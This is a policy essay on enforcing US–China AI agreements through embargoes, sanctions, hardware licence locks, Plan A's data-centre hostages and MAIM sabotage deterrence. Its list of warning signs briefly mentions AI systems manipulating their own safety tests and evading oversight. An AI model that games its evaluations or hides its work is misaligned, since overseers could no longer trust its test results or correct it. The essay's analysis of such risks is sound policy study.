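An embargo on new chips works more slowly, because the target keeps the ones it has. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips would double every year without an embargo and stop growing under one. After one month of the embargo, the country has 94% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. After six months it has 71%, and after a year half. Over several years the loss becomes very large, especially as old chips fail and nobody will repair or replace them. But in Gan's model, a secret project that starts two years into a pause needs less than six months to catch up with the leader. Even if the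 embargo began on the project's first day, it would have reduced the project's expected computing power by less than 30% by then.

The coalition could also restrict access to its best AI models. Chinese developers learn from American systems by training on their outputs (distillation) and by adopting methods that American laboratories have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag of six to seven months would be thirteen to fourteen if its developers could not follow American work so closely. Governments could probably block only part of this learning, since ideas also spread through published research and conversations between engineers.

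| What the coalition withholds | What the target loses | How soon it matters | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented data centres abroad | Remote computing power | Immediately | Chips on its own territory |
| Access to leading AI models | Outputs and methods to copy | Weeks to months | Everything already copied |
| New chips, memory and repairs | Growth and replacements | Months to years | Working clusters |
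| Chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | Future domestic production | Years | Chips already made |
| Wider trade and finance | Income and other imports | Months to years | The AI project itself |

The timings are rough judgements, but it is fairly clear that denial can prevent a country from assembling the hardware for a breakaway and can do little about a breakaway that uses hardware and methods the country already has. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. In the doubling example, an embargo would need almost three years to offset a discovery of that size. A coalition that relies on denial therefore has to start early, preferably before the target builds up a large stock of chips.

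### Throttling trade to get a deal

Economic pressure might also help to create an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* explains that Beijing was suspicious because a slowdown binding both countries would preserve the American lead. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting limits just as that advantage began to matter.

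In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a threat could help. Suppose continued racing is worth 10 to China and a deal that freezes it in second place is worth 6. China would refuse the deal, and would still refuse if Washington improved the terms until the deal was worth 8. If Washington also threatened restrictions that would reduce the value of racing from 10 to 7, China would sign. The threat would replace further concessions, but it would have failed on the original terms because a deal worth 6 is still worse for China than racing at 7.

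The example also depends on the United States lifting the threat once China signs. If the restrictions stayed in place, the deal would be worth only 5 to China, and racing would look better again. This is a problem for the version of pacing proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which combines a slowdown with tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. Export controls give China no reason to agree to a deal if it will face them either way.

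American chip policy already allows a flow of exports that the government could throttle. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes the rules for Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States began to license for sale to China in January 2026. Shipments to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic American sales of the chip, and each shipment carries a 25% tariff. Washington could lower the cap if talks stalled and raise it as China met its commitments. The H200 may be the wrong product for this, though, since Beijing has reportedly said it will approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. High-bandwidth memory looks more promising. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, China has sought relief from the controls on it, which suggests that Chinese firms can't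 easily do without it.

China can restrict trade too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump backed down after his 2025 trade war brought heavy Chinese retaliation. After the chip rule of November 2026, China extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, but a researcher at its commerce ministry told The Straits Times that China might still act later.

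This is a serious objection to using American pressure alone to force a deal. The United States could reduce its exposure with stockpiles and new mines, but that would take years, and its allies would need a way to share the losses. The same dependence is an advantage for a mutual agreement, because China would have little reason to trust one it could not enforce, and the events of 2025 suggest that it can impose costs that an American president takes seriously. But each country might fear the other's retaliation enough to let violations pass.

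### Warning signs and agreed brakes

A threat may get a government to sign, but the parties still have to decide what conduct should trigger a response. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they settle this before a crisis. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. She would not negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. Instead, governments would agree on early warning signs, and on the development work that must slow or stop if dangerous capabilities are approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Her examples of warning signs include:

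- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own safety tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing use
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what an AI system is doing

Wagman thinks the two governments can both hold back without trusting each other or agreeing about censorship, surveillance or military AI. Neither gains from losing control of a system that can evade oversight or speed up the development of its successors. Each needs enough confidence that the other is also holding back, and Wagman thinks this is possible if cheating is likely enough to be detected, and the consequences severe enough, that it isn't worth the risk.

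Her proposal would help with a capability jump that stays within the compute limits, because reaching the warning sign would itself create a duty to slow down. A government that refused would be in violation, and the others could impose penalties they had already agreed on.

Governments can detect a new data centre from satellite images and electricity records, but these can't show how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman points out that this addresses the measurement problem within a laboratory, but each government would still doubt what the other reported. If an AI system manipulated its tests, the evidence on its other capabilities would also become less reliable.

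The parties would also have to decide who must slow down. If only the country that reaches a warning sign must do so, its rival can use the time to catch up, and the leader will be tempted to dispute the evidence. If both must slow down, the follower is again held in second place, which China objects to.

### Legal routes to joint sanctions

A Security Council resolution is the most complete legal basis for sanctions. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Council can require every member state to cut trade, finance and communications with a target. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. One could conceivably pass if the United States and China want to stop a third country and can persuade Britain, France and Russia not to veto it, but not if the United States or China is the target.

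A coalition can apply considerable pressure without the UN. States are generally free to refuse visas or withhold aid. They can also refuse export licences unless a trade agreement forbids it. The main treaty on trade in goods has an exception for essential security interests, including in an "emergency in international relations". International law also permits countermeasures, in which a state injured by a violation suspends some of its own obligations to the violator, in proportion to the injury, until the violation stops.

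If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the Netherlands might struggle to show that it was specifically harmed and so counts as an injured state. The 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the UN body that works to codify international law, the International Law Commission, cover cases like this. If breaching an obligation radically changes the position of every other party, all of them count as injured. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. The parties to an AI agreement could specify that its limits belong in this category, which would give each supplier country a firmer basis for acting.

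Groups of suppliers have coordinated controls before. During the Cold War, Western governments used an informal committee, CoCom, to restrict exports, including semiconductors, to the communist bloc. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear technology today. Neither body has needed the Security Council to approve its rules.

Countries outside such a group can profit by selling what its members withhold, or by reselling what they buy from members. Any embargo faces this free-riding problem, but the same few suppliers can limit it by controlling what third countries receive. The American rule of November 2026 adds licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China.

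Secondary sanctions go further by making banks and data-centre companies choose between doing business with the target and keeping access to the sanctioning countries' markets, currency or technology. A firm that needs Nvidia chips or dollar payments will usually drop the target. But governments resent the practice, and European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American secondary sanctions. The United States also needs cooperation from Southeast Asian countries that, as NDTV notes, Trump's tariffs alienated.

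Rewards may matter as much as threats. When the Trump administration was replacing a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised it to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage. An AI agreement could similarly reward reliable members with quicker access to supervised hardware.

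A simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026) also offers some weak evidence about which coalitions would form. Language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by American chip controls. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included members from both the American and the Chinese side, and the uncommitted countries joined the Western group. Such simulations can't predict what governments will do, but the result fits the recent record. It is easier to imagine a coalition against China than the joint American and Chinese coalition that Scher and colleagues need.

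### Deciding before the violation

Even a single government can be slow to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for the November 2026 rule while other advisers resisted, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). During those months, China could still get computing power through the loophole. A coalition that began to negotiate only after a violation would probably take longer.

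The parties could shorten this by agreeing on their response when they sign. The best-known model is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so an ally of Iran could not block the sanctions by itself.

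An AI agreement could work the same way. Each party would pass sanctions laws in advance and suspend them while the others complied. If a complaint remained unresolved after, say, a week, the suspension would end unless the Executive Council agreed to extend it. An accused founder could then not block sanctions by withholding consent. However, a false or malicious accusation could set off a trade war between the two countries the agreement most needs. Requiring a finding by the technical body would reduce that risk, provided neither founder could veto the finding. The parties could also begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending cloud access, and move on to chips and machines only if the violation continued.

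Automatic rules still depend on governments to carry them out. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise it.

In the earlier worked example, a capability jump reduced the chance of a timely penalty to 0.168, and deterrence would have required a penalty of about 179 when only 25 was available. Suppose agreed triggers raised the chance that other states act from 0.7 to 0.95, and the chance that the penalty hurts in time from 0.3 to 0.7. The overall chance would rise to 0.532, and a penalty of about 56 would be enough. That is a large improvement, but the coalition would still have to more than double the penalty it could impose. Deterrence would be much easier if the triggers took effect at the first warning signs, when the gain from breaking away was still 10 and the target still needed its suppliers.

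## The case for building enforcement into the agreement

Sanctions start after a state has broken the agreement, and the violator keeps its chips and methods while they take effect. Some writers therefore want most of the enforcement built into the agreement itself. If a government broke away, its hardware would stop working, its rivals would already have its discovery, or they would be able to reach its newest data centres. In the earlier inequality, sanctions increase the penalty, while built-in terms mainly reduce the gain from breaking away and lengthen breakout time. Those effects matter more after a capability jump, when even a very large penalty may arrive too late.

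Governments pay for this in advance. Each has to make itself vulnerable to the other before anyone has done anything wrong.

### Keys to each other's chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what states could do with a device that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device contains a second processor that can report what the chip has computed and can stop the chip from computing.

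One way to build in enforcement is to require an operating licence for AI chips. Each chip runs only while it holds a valid code, and someone has to keep signing new ones. If China signs the codes for American chips and the United States signs those for Chinese chips, each can halt the other's AI industry by no longer signing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto often. It is mainly meant to give a country that is falling behind leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that advance the frontier and leave ordinary AI services alone, but it is harder to build because the hardware would have to recognise those runs.

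The other approach is to program shared rules into a device on each chip. The device might block training above a compute threshold unless the model had passed certain safety checks. The rules could be changed only if a set of approvers, probably the major powers, had all signed the new ones. A government could then not remove the limits on its existing chips by repealing a law. It could make new chips without the device, but that would take time, and the other governments could react.

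| Arrangement | Who can halt a country's chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Nobody | It relies on others to respond |
| Licence from the rival | The rival alone | The rival can use it for blackmail |
| Licence from any one of several states | All of those states together | A violator can license its own chips |
| Shared rules in the chip | Nobody, but the chip refuses forbidden work | A state that breaks the lock gains an advantage over states that can't |

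Neither bloc would trust a device that the other had made. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two control processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, and so would have good reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think governments could tolerate overhead rising from, say, 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. A bigger difficulty is that almost all AI chips in existence when the scheme began would lack the device, so inspectors would have to track them by other means.

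### When a key-holder abuses its power

A government that can switch off its rival's data centres might threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The rival could retaliate in kind, but the threat of retaliation deters only a country with as much to lose. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the example of a China whose economy relied less on AI chips than America's did, and which might therefore gain an advantage if both countries lost their chips.

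One protection is to let any of several major states license a chip, so that it stops working only if all of them refuse. This also means the others could not stop a founding state, because it would license its own chips. The parties could forbid that, but in a deal between two countries, the rival would again be the only one able to license a state's chips.

Shared rules have a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie would have each version of the rules expire after about three months, so that every chip has to install the latest one. If the approvers fail to agree on a replacement, the chips lock, and any approver can exploit that deadline to demand concessions. To prevent this, they would let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the old rules. With only two approvers, a majority means both of them, so either can still lock the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature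 is enough, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, because the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

Aarne and Petrie propose technical fixes for the secret extension, such as signing devices that number every signature so that a government can't issue two conflicting ones. They are more worried about a state that finds a flaw and unlocks its own chips in large numbers. That state could then refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer followed. They think this possibility alone might make shared rules unacceptable to major powers.

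A fallback would reduce the harm from abuse. If a licence or a set of rules lapsed, small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could still run models that the parties had already approved. A country would lose its frontier research but keep the AI in its hospitals and banks. The smaller damage would also make the veto easier to use. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the device.

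### Locks and quick reactions

After all this, Aarne and Petrie lean towards agreements without locks. Their reasoning uses a simple model in which continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, r the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and s the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Each side keeps to the agreement while

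V × (1 − r) × s < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state complies as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. If the agreement only requires reporting, the other side can restart its programme as soon as it detects a violation, so the first defector's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. If the rules are enforced through the chips, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions gets a longer head start, because the others must first work out how to bypass them on their own chips.

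In the same model, if a capability jump raised one country's chance of winning to 90%, breaking away would be worth 1.215, and the country would leave unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 26%. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model slightly overstates the agreement's appeal because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone. Most governments would rather lose to other people than to an AI system nobody controls, so gambling on a race is more attractive to them than it is in the model.

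They would instead prefer a lock if a violation lasting only a few hours could be decisive, because even a quick reaction would then be too slow and only a lock would help. In 2025 they found that scenario implausible, but it is close to the one that most troubles critics of Plan A, the most detailed proposal for built-in enforcement.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, written as a year-by-year scenario. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Companies keep training and selling AI under a ceiling on capability, which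 both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He would have companies publish their AI research, so that no laboratory or country could keep a breakthrough to itself. Capability would grow mainly through more compute, and only slowly through new methods. A government can switch off or destroy a data centre, but it cannot undo the invention of an algorithm. Kokotajlo also thinks that a larger model of a familiar kind is less likely to escape control than a new kind of model. Plentiful compute would let developers choose a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient.

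But all that compute would make a breakdown more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away by 2033, simply because it has more chips. The plan therefore offers two ways to make the growth reversible. New chips would regularly need a code from the rival country. Each side would also build its new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

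If the deal collapsed, China could try to seize the American data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could try to seize the Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before handing them over. Both countries would then lose their new hardware without anyone firing missiles at Virginia or Beijing. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

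### What each side keeps if the deal collapses

Each country would hold a reserve that its rival could not destroy, matching the chips it had before the deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the plan, works through the consequences using the project's own estimates.

| Share of the world's AI compute | United States | China | Other countries |
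|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040, with the deal in force | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Protected reserves, after destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The American advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. If China punished an American violation by destroying the data centres, it would therefore weaken its own position in the race that followed. The United States would suffer a huge economic loss but improve its position relative to China, so China has reason to worry that the United States might one day welcome a collapse.

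Both sides would keep their knowledge after the destruction. China would still have everything American companies had published, and probably much better chip technology than it has today. Both countries would also know the methods the deal had banned as too dangerous, since researchers would have published those too, and a violator could use them immediately. Davidson adds that a violator could copy its newest model out of a data centre before losing the building. Destruction would thus roughly restore the old balance of hardware, but both countries would start the new race with far better methods than they had before the deal.

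If neither side destroyed anything, the situation would be much worse. The project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. Davidson reads its figures as implying that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Other governments would have that long to detect it, agree on a response and act.

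Destroying data centres alone would not be enough. A violator that still had its chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon rebuild, so Plan A places the factories and robots in exposed zones too. Davidson writes that by the late 2030s, destroying everything in these zones would mean losing most of the physical economy.

### Whether anyone would press the button

Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly enough, or that a government could destroy the violator's data centres before the violator moved to defend them. His main worry is that the government would choose not to attack. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear first strike would also stop China from punishing the violation.

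Kokotajlo replies that the action is meant to be expensive, because he doesn't want governments to destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute. He thinks they would still do it to prevent something worse, for example if a rival were about to disempower them completely.

That defence is reasonable for the early years of the deal but gets weaker with time. Suppose a government rates complete defeat by its rival as a loss of 100, and the destruction of its own new data centres as a loss of 5. If destroying the rival's compute would remove the danger but lead to the loss of its own data centres, the government should act once it sees more than a 5% chance of defeat. If the economy later depends so heavily on AI that losing the data centres would be a loss of 40, the government should act only if the chance of defeat exceeds 40%. The more prosperity Plan A brings, the more seriously a state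 could violate the deal before its rival would have reason to act.

Governments would also disagree about how great the danger was. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might back down if an American company presented a plausible safety case and went ahead. He considers this better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety. Davidson would weigh the extra compute against that benefit.

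Among other options, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a single false alarm could then wipe out much of two economies. His more practical alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, there would be no large stock of new chips to exploit. If the approach failed, governments could add compute later, which would be much easier than destroying it. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. Its main drawback, as Davidson admits, is that improving software is probably a less safe way to raise capability than adding compute. Unlike a data centre, better software can also leak to a covert project.

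Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo would pick other hosts if these refused, and expects some countries to want the role because it would give them influence over AI. But a host with soldiers near the site could also threaten to destroy it. And once Europe had its own frontier data centres, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

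### Disputes that don't justify destruction

Most disagreements would be less serious than an attempt to build superintelligence. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators do not, because safety tests are done before release and these systems would keep changing afterwards. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and eventually both countries ban the technique.

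*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal because it describes in great detail how each country could ruin the other, but provides almost no procedure for settling disputes before that point. International agreements usually narrow the scope for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was supposed to do. The author suspects the gap is deliberate, because any procedure that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries a deciding vote.

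In reply, Kokotajlo defended leaving governments to handle cases as they arise, said that even this would be a big improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the point about adoption, because a government is unlikely to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would resolve ordinary disputes.

The signing process that Aarne and Petrie describe would fill part of the gap, because it specifies what happens when talks fail. Either the old rules continue or the chips fall back to approved uses. With two founders, somebody would still have to choose between those defaults. The choice matters because, if the old rules continue, deadlock favours whoever has found something new to do that those rules don't prohibit.

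### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, outsiders could see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, including training code, experiments and model designs. Model weights and customers' data would stay private. This openness would reduce the reward for breaking away, because a company would gain little lead from a discovery that its rivals could read about. It should also speed up the detection of violations. Kokotajlo contrasts this openness with monthly audits, which leave a company free to do as it likes between visits. With public logs, rival companies would be watching all the time, and they have the expertise to spot a violation and a motive to report it.

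In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the current limits on outside inspection. When METR reported on the risks at several leading companies, it had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and the companies could redact what they had shared. Inspectors under such limits might easily miss an unexpected breakthrough.

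The same author admits that full transparency would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. The United States would also give up much of its lead over China. Goldstein and Salib argued that China would never accept permanent second place. Plan A meets that objection by offering something close to a tie, which makes the deal easier for China to sign and harder for the United States. Davidson fears that if the deal later failed, China's industrial strength would let it win the race, probably leading to a dictatorship. China might also refuse to sign if its leaders believe they will catch up anyway.

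Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies, then negotiating only if China raced ahead. He argues that Chinese developers copy so much American work that slowing American progress would slow theirs too.

Publication would also help a covert project. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter proposed restricting such knowledge to people with security clearance, and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then have the algorithm, and each could secretly run it.

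Kokotajlo's main answer is that hidden projects would have too little compute to keep up. He says that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open ones could do it in months, so the world would be in even greater danger without a deal. This is true, but the deal would hold the open projects back, and a project that ignored the ceiling could use their published methods to overtake them.

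### Limits that move

An agreement could also try to cope with sudden jumps in capability by changing its limits as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues would allow a technical body to lower their compute thresholds when methods improve. To keep pace with the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training would have to fall by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. It would reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which monitoring begins in the draft, after about four years at the slow rate and little more than one year at the fast rate.

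By then the threshold would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips, or compliance with the limit would be voluntary.

A fixed schedule also can't account for a sudden discovery. A discovery as large as the transformer, which reduced the compute needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, would cancel out almost two years of scheduled reductions at the slow rate. The technical body could lower the limit again afterwards, but the country would already have its new system.

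Plan A limits what AI systems can do, so in principle a sudden jump past that limit would break the rules however little compute the country had used. The weak point is measurement. Aarne and Petrie note that capability limits require tests that still work when a developer is trying to fool them, and they think such tests would be hard to design. A capability limit also doesn't stop a country with more chips from running many more copies of a permitted system.

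Limits on research could make jumps rarer. Kokotajlo suggests a domestic rule that AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that about half now goes to research. Inspectors could check the split without understanding the experiments, and he thinks the rule would slow progress by perhaps a quarter to a half. It would not prevent a jump that came from a small team's very good idea.

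When one party has such an idea, the others need to share in it, or at least know about it. Without requiring countries to publish everything, an agreement could require each to report breakthroughs to the others and give them access to its leading models. Aarne and Petrie describe how a model could run privately on another state's hardware, where the user couldn't copy its weights or remove its safeguards and the developer couldn't take it back. The developer could charge a market price. The leader would keep much of the commercial reward but lose most of the strategic advantage, without anyone having to accuse it of wrongdoing.

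A country that expected to lead would have little reason to accept this duty. It would rather promise not to build weapons that threaten its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and keep everything else. Aarne and Petrie warn that trailing countries that settle for such a promise may be far behind by the time an unforeseen weapon appears, so they should bargain for shared access while they still have leverage.

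### Ways out

If the terms can't absorb a jump, members may want to leave. Finke surveyed eight treaty regimes on arms and the environment and found that none of them set criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave. The notice periods vary widely:

- three months in the Biological Weapons Convention and in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals
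- six months in the original START treaty of 1991
- a year in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and longer if the departing state is at war
- a year in the Paris Agreement on climate change, but only after three years of membership
- two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, after a minimum term of about 14 years

These clauses don't cover every way a government can stop cooperating. In 2023 Russia alleged American violations of New START and suspended its participation without withdrawing from the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it.

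Finke based the four-month withdrawal period in his proposed AI agreement on how quickly an outsider could build a frontier data centre. The fastest build so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build should take twelve months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke says the period would need to change if construction sped up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

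Without a clause allowing withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would make leaving difficult. Article 54 allows a state to withdraw if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal permits it only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Otherwise a state would have to rely on Article 62, which covers unforeseen changes of circumstances. If the treaty had a rule for capability jumps, a state probably couldn't use Article 62 when one happened, because the parties would have foreseen it. The rule would therefore have to supply its own remedy.

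Finke also proposes ending the agreement after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed term gives every member a chance to renegotiate without accusing anyone. But five years is far too long to wait after a capability jump, and AI companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

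Shorter licence terms, enforced by the hardware, would work better against a jump that broke no rule. Suppose every large AI cluster needed a new licence from the rival country every three months, and one country made a sudden advance with a permitted amount of compute. Its rival could decline to renew the licence until the leader shared the new method or accepted a limit on its use, without having to prove a violation, agree on sanctions with other governments or leave the agreement. The wait would be six weeks on average and three months at most, compared with the 5.74 months that a follower in Gan's model needs to catch up two years into a pause. The leader could still move its new system to older chips that have no lock, and if the discovery had greatly reduced the compute needed to run the system, a few of those chips might be enough.

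## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Sanctions work best with a coalition, and hardware locks work only if the leading country installed them before it pulled ahead. A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without a coalition or preinstalled locks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a strategy on this threat and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has less reason to try.

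The argument starts from the commitment problem. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that leave even nuclear-armed rivals defenceless, so its rivals would rather act while they still can. They would also want to act because a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals could sabotage frontier AI projects, which depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide, laboratories with lax security and a fragile supply of chips.

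The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), describes the proposal's escalation as starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the saboteur see whether that step is enough.

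Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes two claims in the MAIM paper. The first is that MAIM already describes the world, because great powers have both the motive and the means to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. The second is that governments should make this situation more stable. They could tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid hardening their data centres against attack. Abecassis questions the first claim, asking why states in 2025 seemed to be doing nothing more than restricting exports if sabotage is the default. It is plausible that no project had yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke them, but in that case the claim remains largely untested.

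### Speed without a coalition

In the earlier example of a stock that doubles every year, a country under an embargo on new chips would still have 71% of its expected computing power after six months. Sabotage that disabled a large data centre would remove that centre's computing power at once. A prepared government could act within days of deciding to, without persuading the Netherlands or Taiwan to join in, and the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would hardly need new instructions.

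MAIM also covers a capability jump that breaks no rule, because rivals respond to whatever they find intolerable. A country that began a recursion with a permitted amount of compute would be keeping to its agreement but would still give its rivals grounds to act.

These advantages matter only after a violation is detected. In the earlier worked example, a jump cut the chance that a penalty would take effect in time from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowered the overall chance of a timely penalty to 0.168. If sabotage restored the 0.9, the overall chance would return to 0.504. But if the jump came from a hidden discovery and the chance of detecting it fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the overall chance would be 0.189, barely above the 0.168 for sanctions.

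### Noticing in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the MAIM proposal relies too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and they are harder to see from abroad. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although R1 was a commercial product that nobody was trying to hide.

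Mistakes in the other direction could be equally dangerous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud service. Governments may also spread false information about their progress. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its research, so the surveillance that MAIM needs could raise tensions.

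Analysts disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would outrun any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A government that needed two months to notice a recursion and agree on a response could act in time if the process took a year, but not if it took three weeks. Delaney observes that MAIM suits a moderate pace of progress, because a rival would find out too late if progress were too fast, and the leader might never gain an advantage worth sabotaging if it were slow enough. He thinks a large jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

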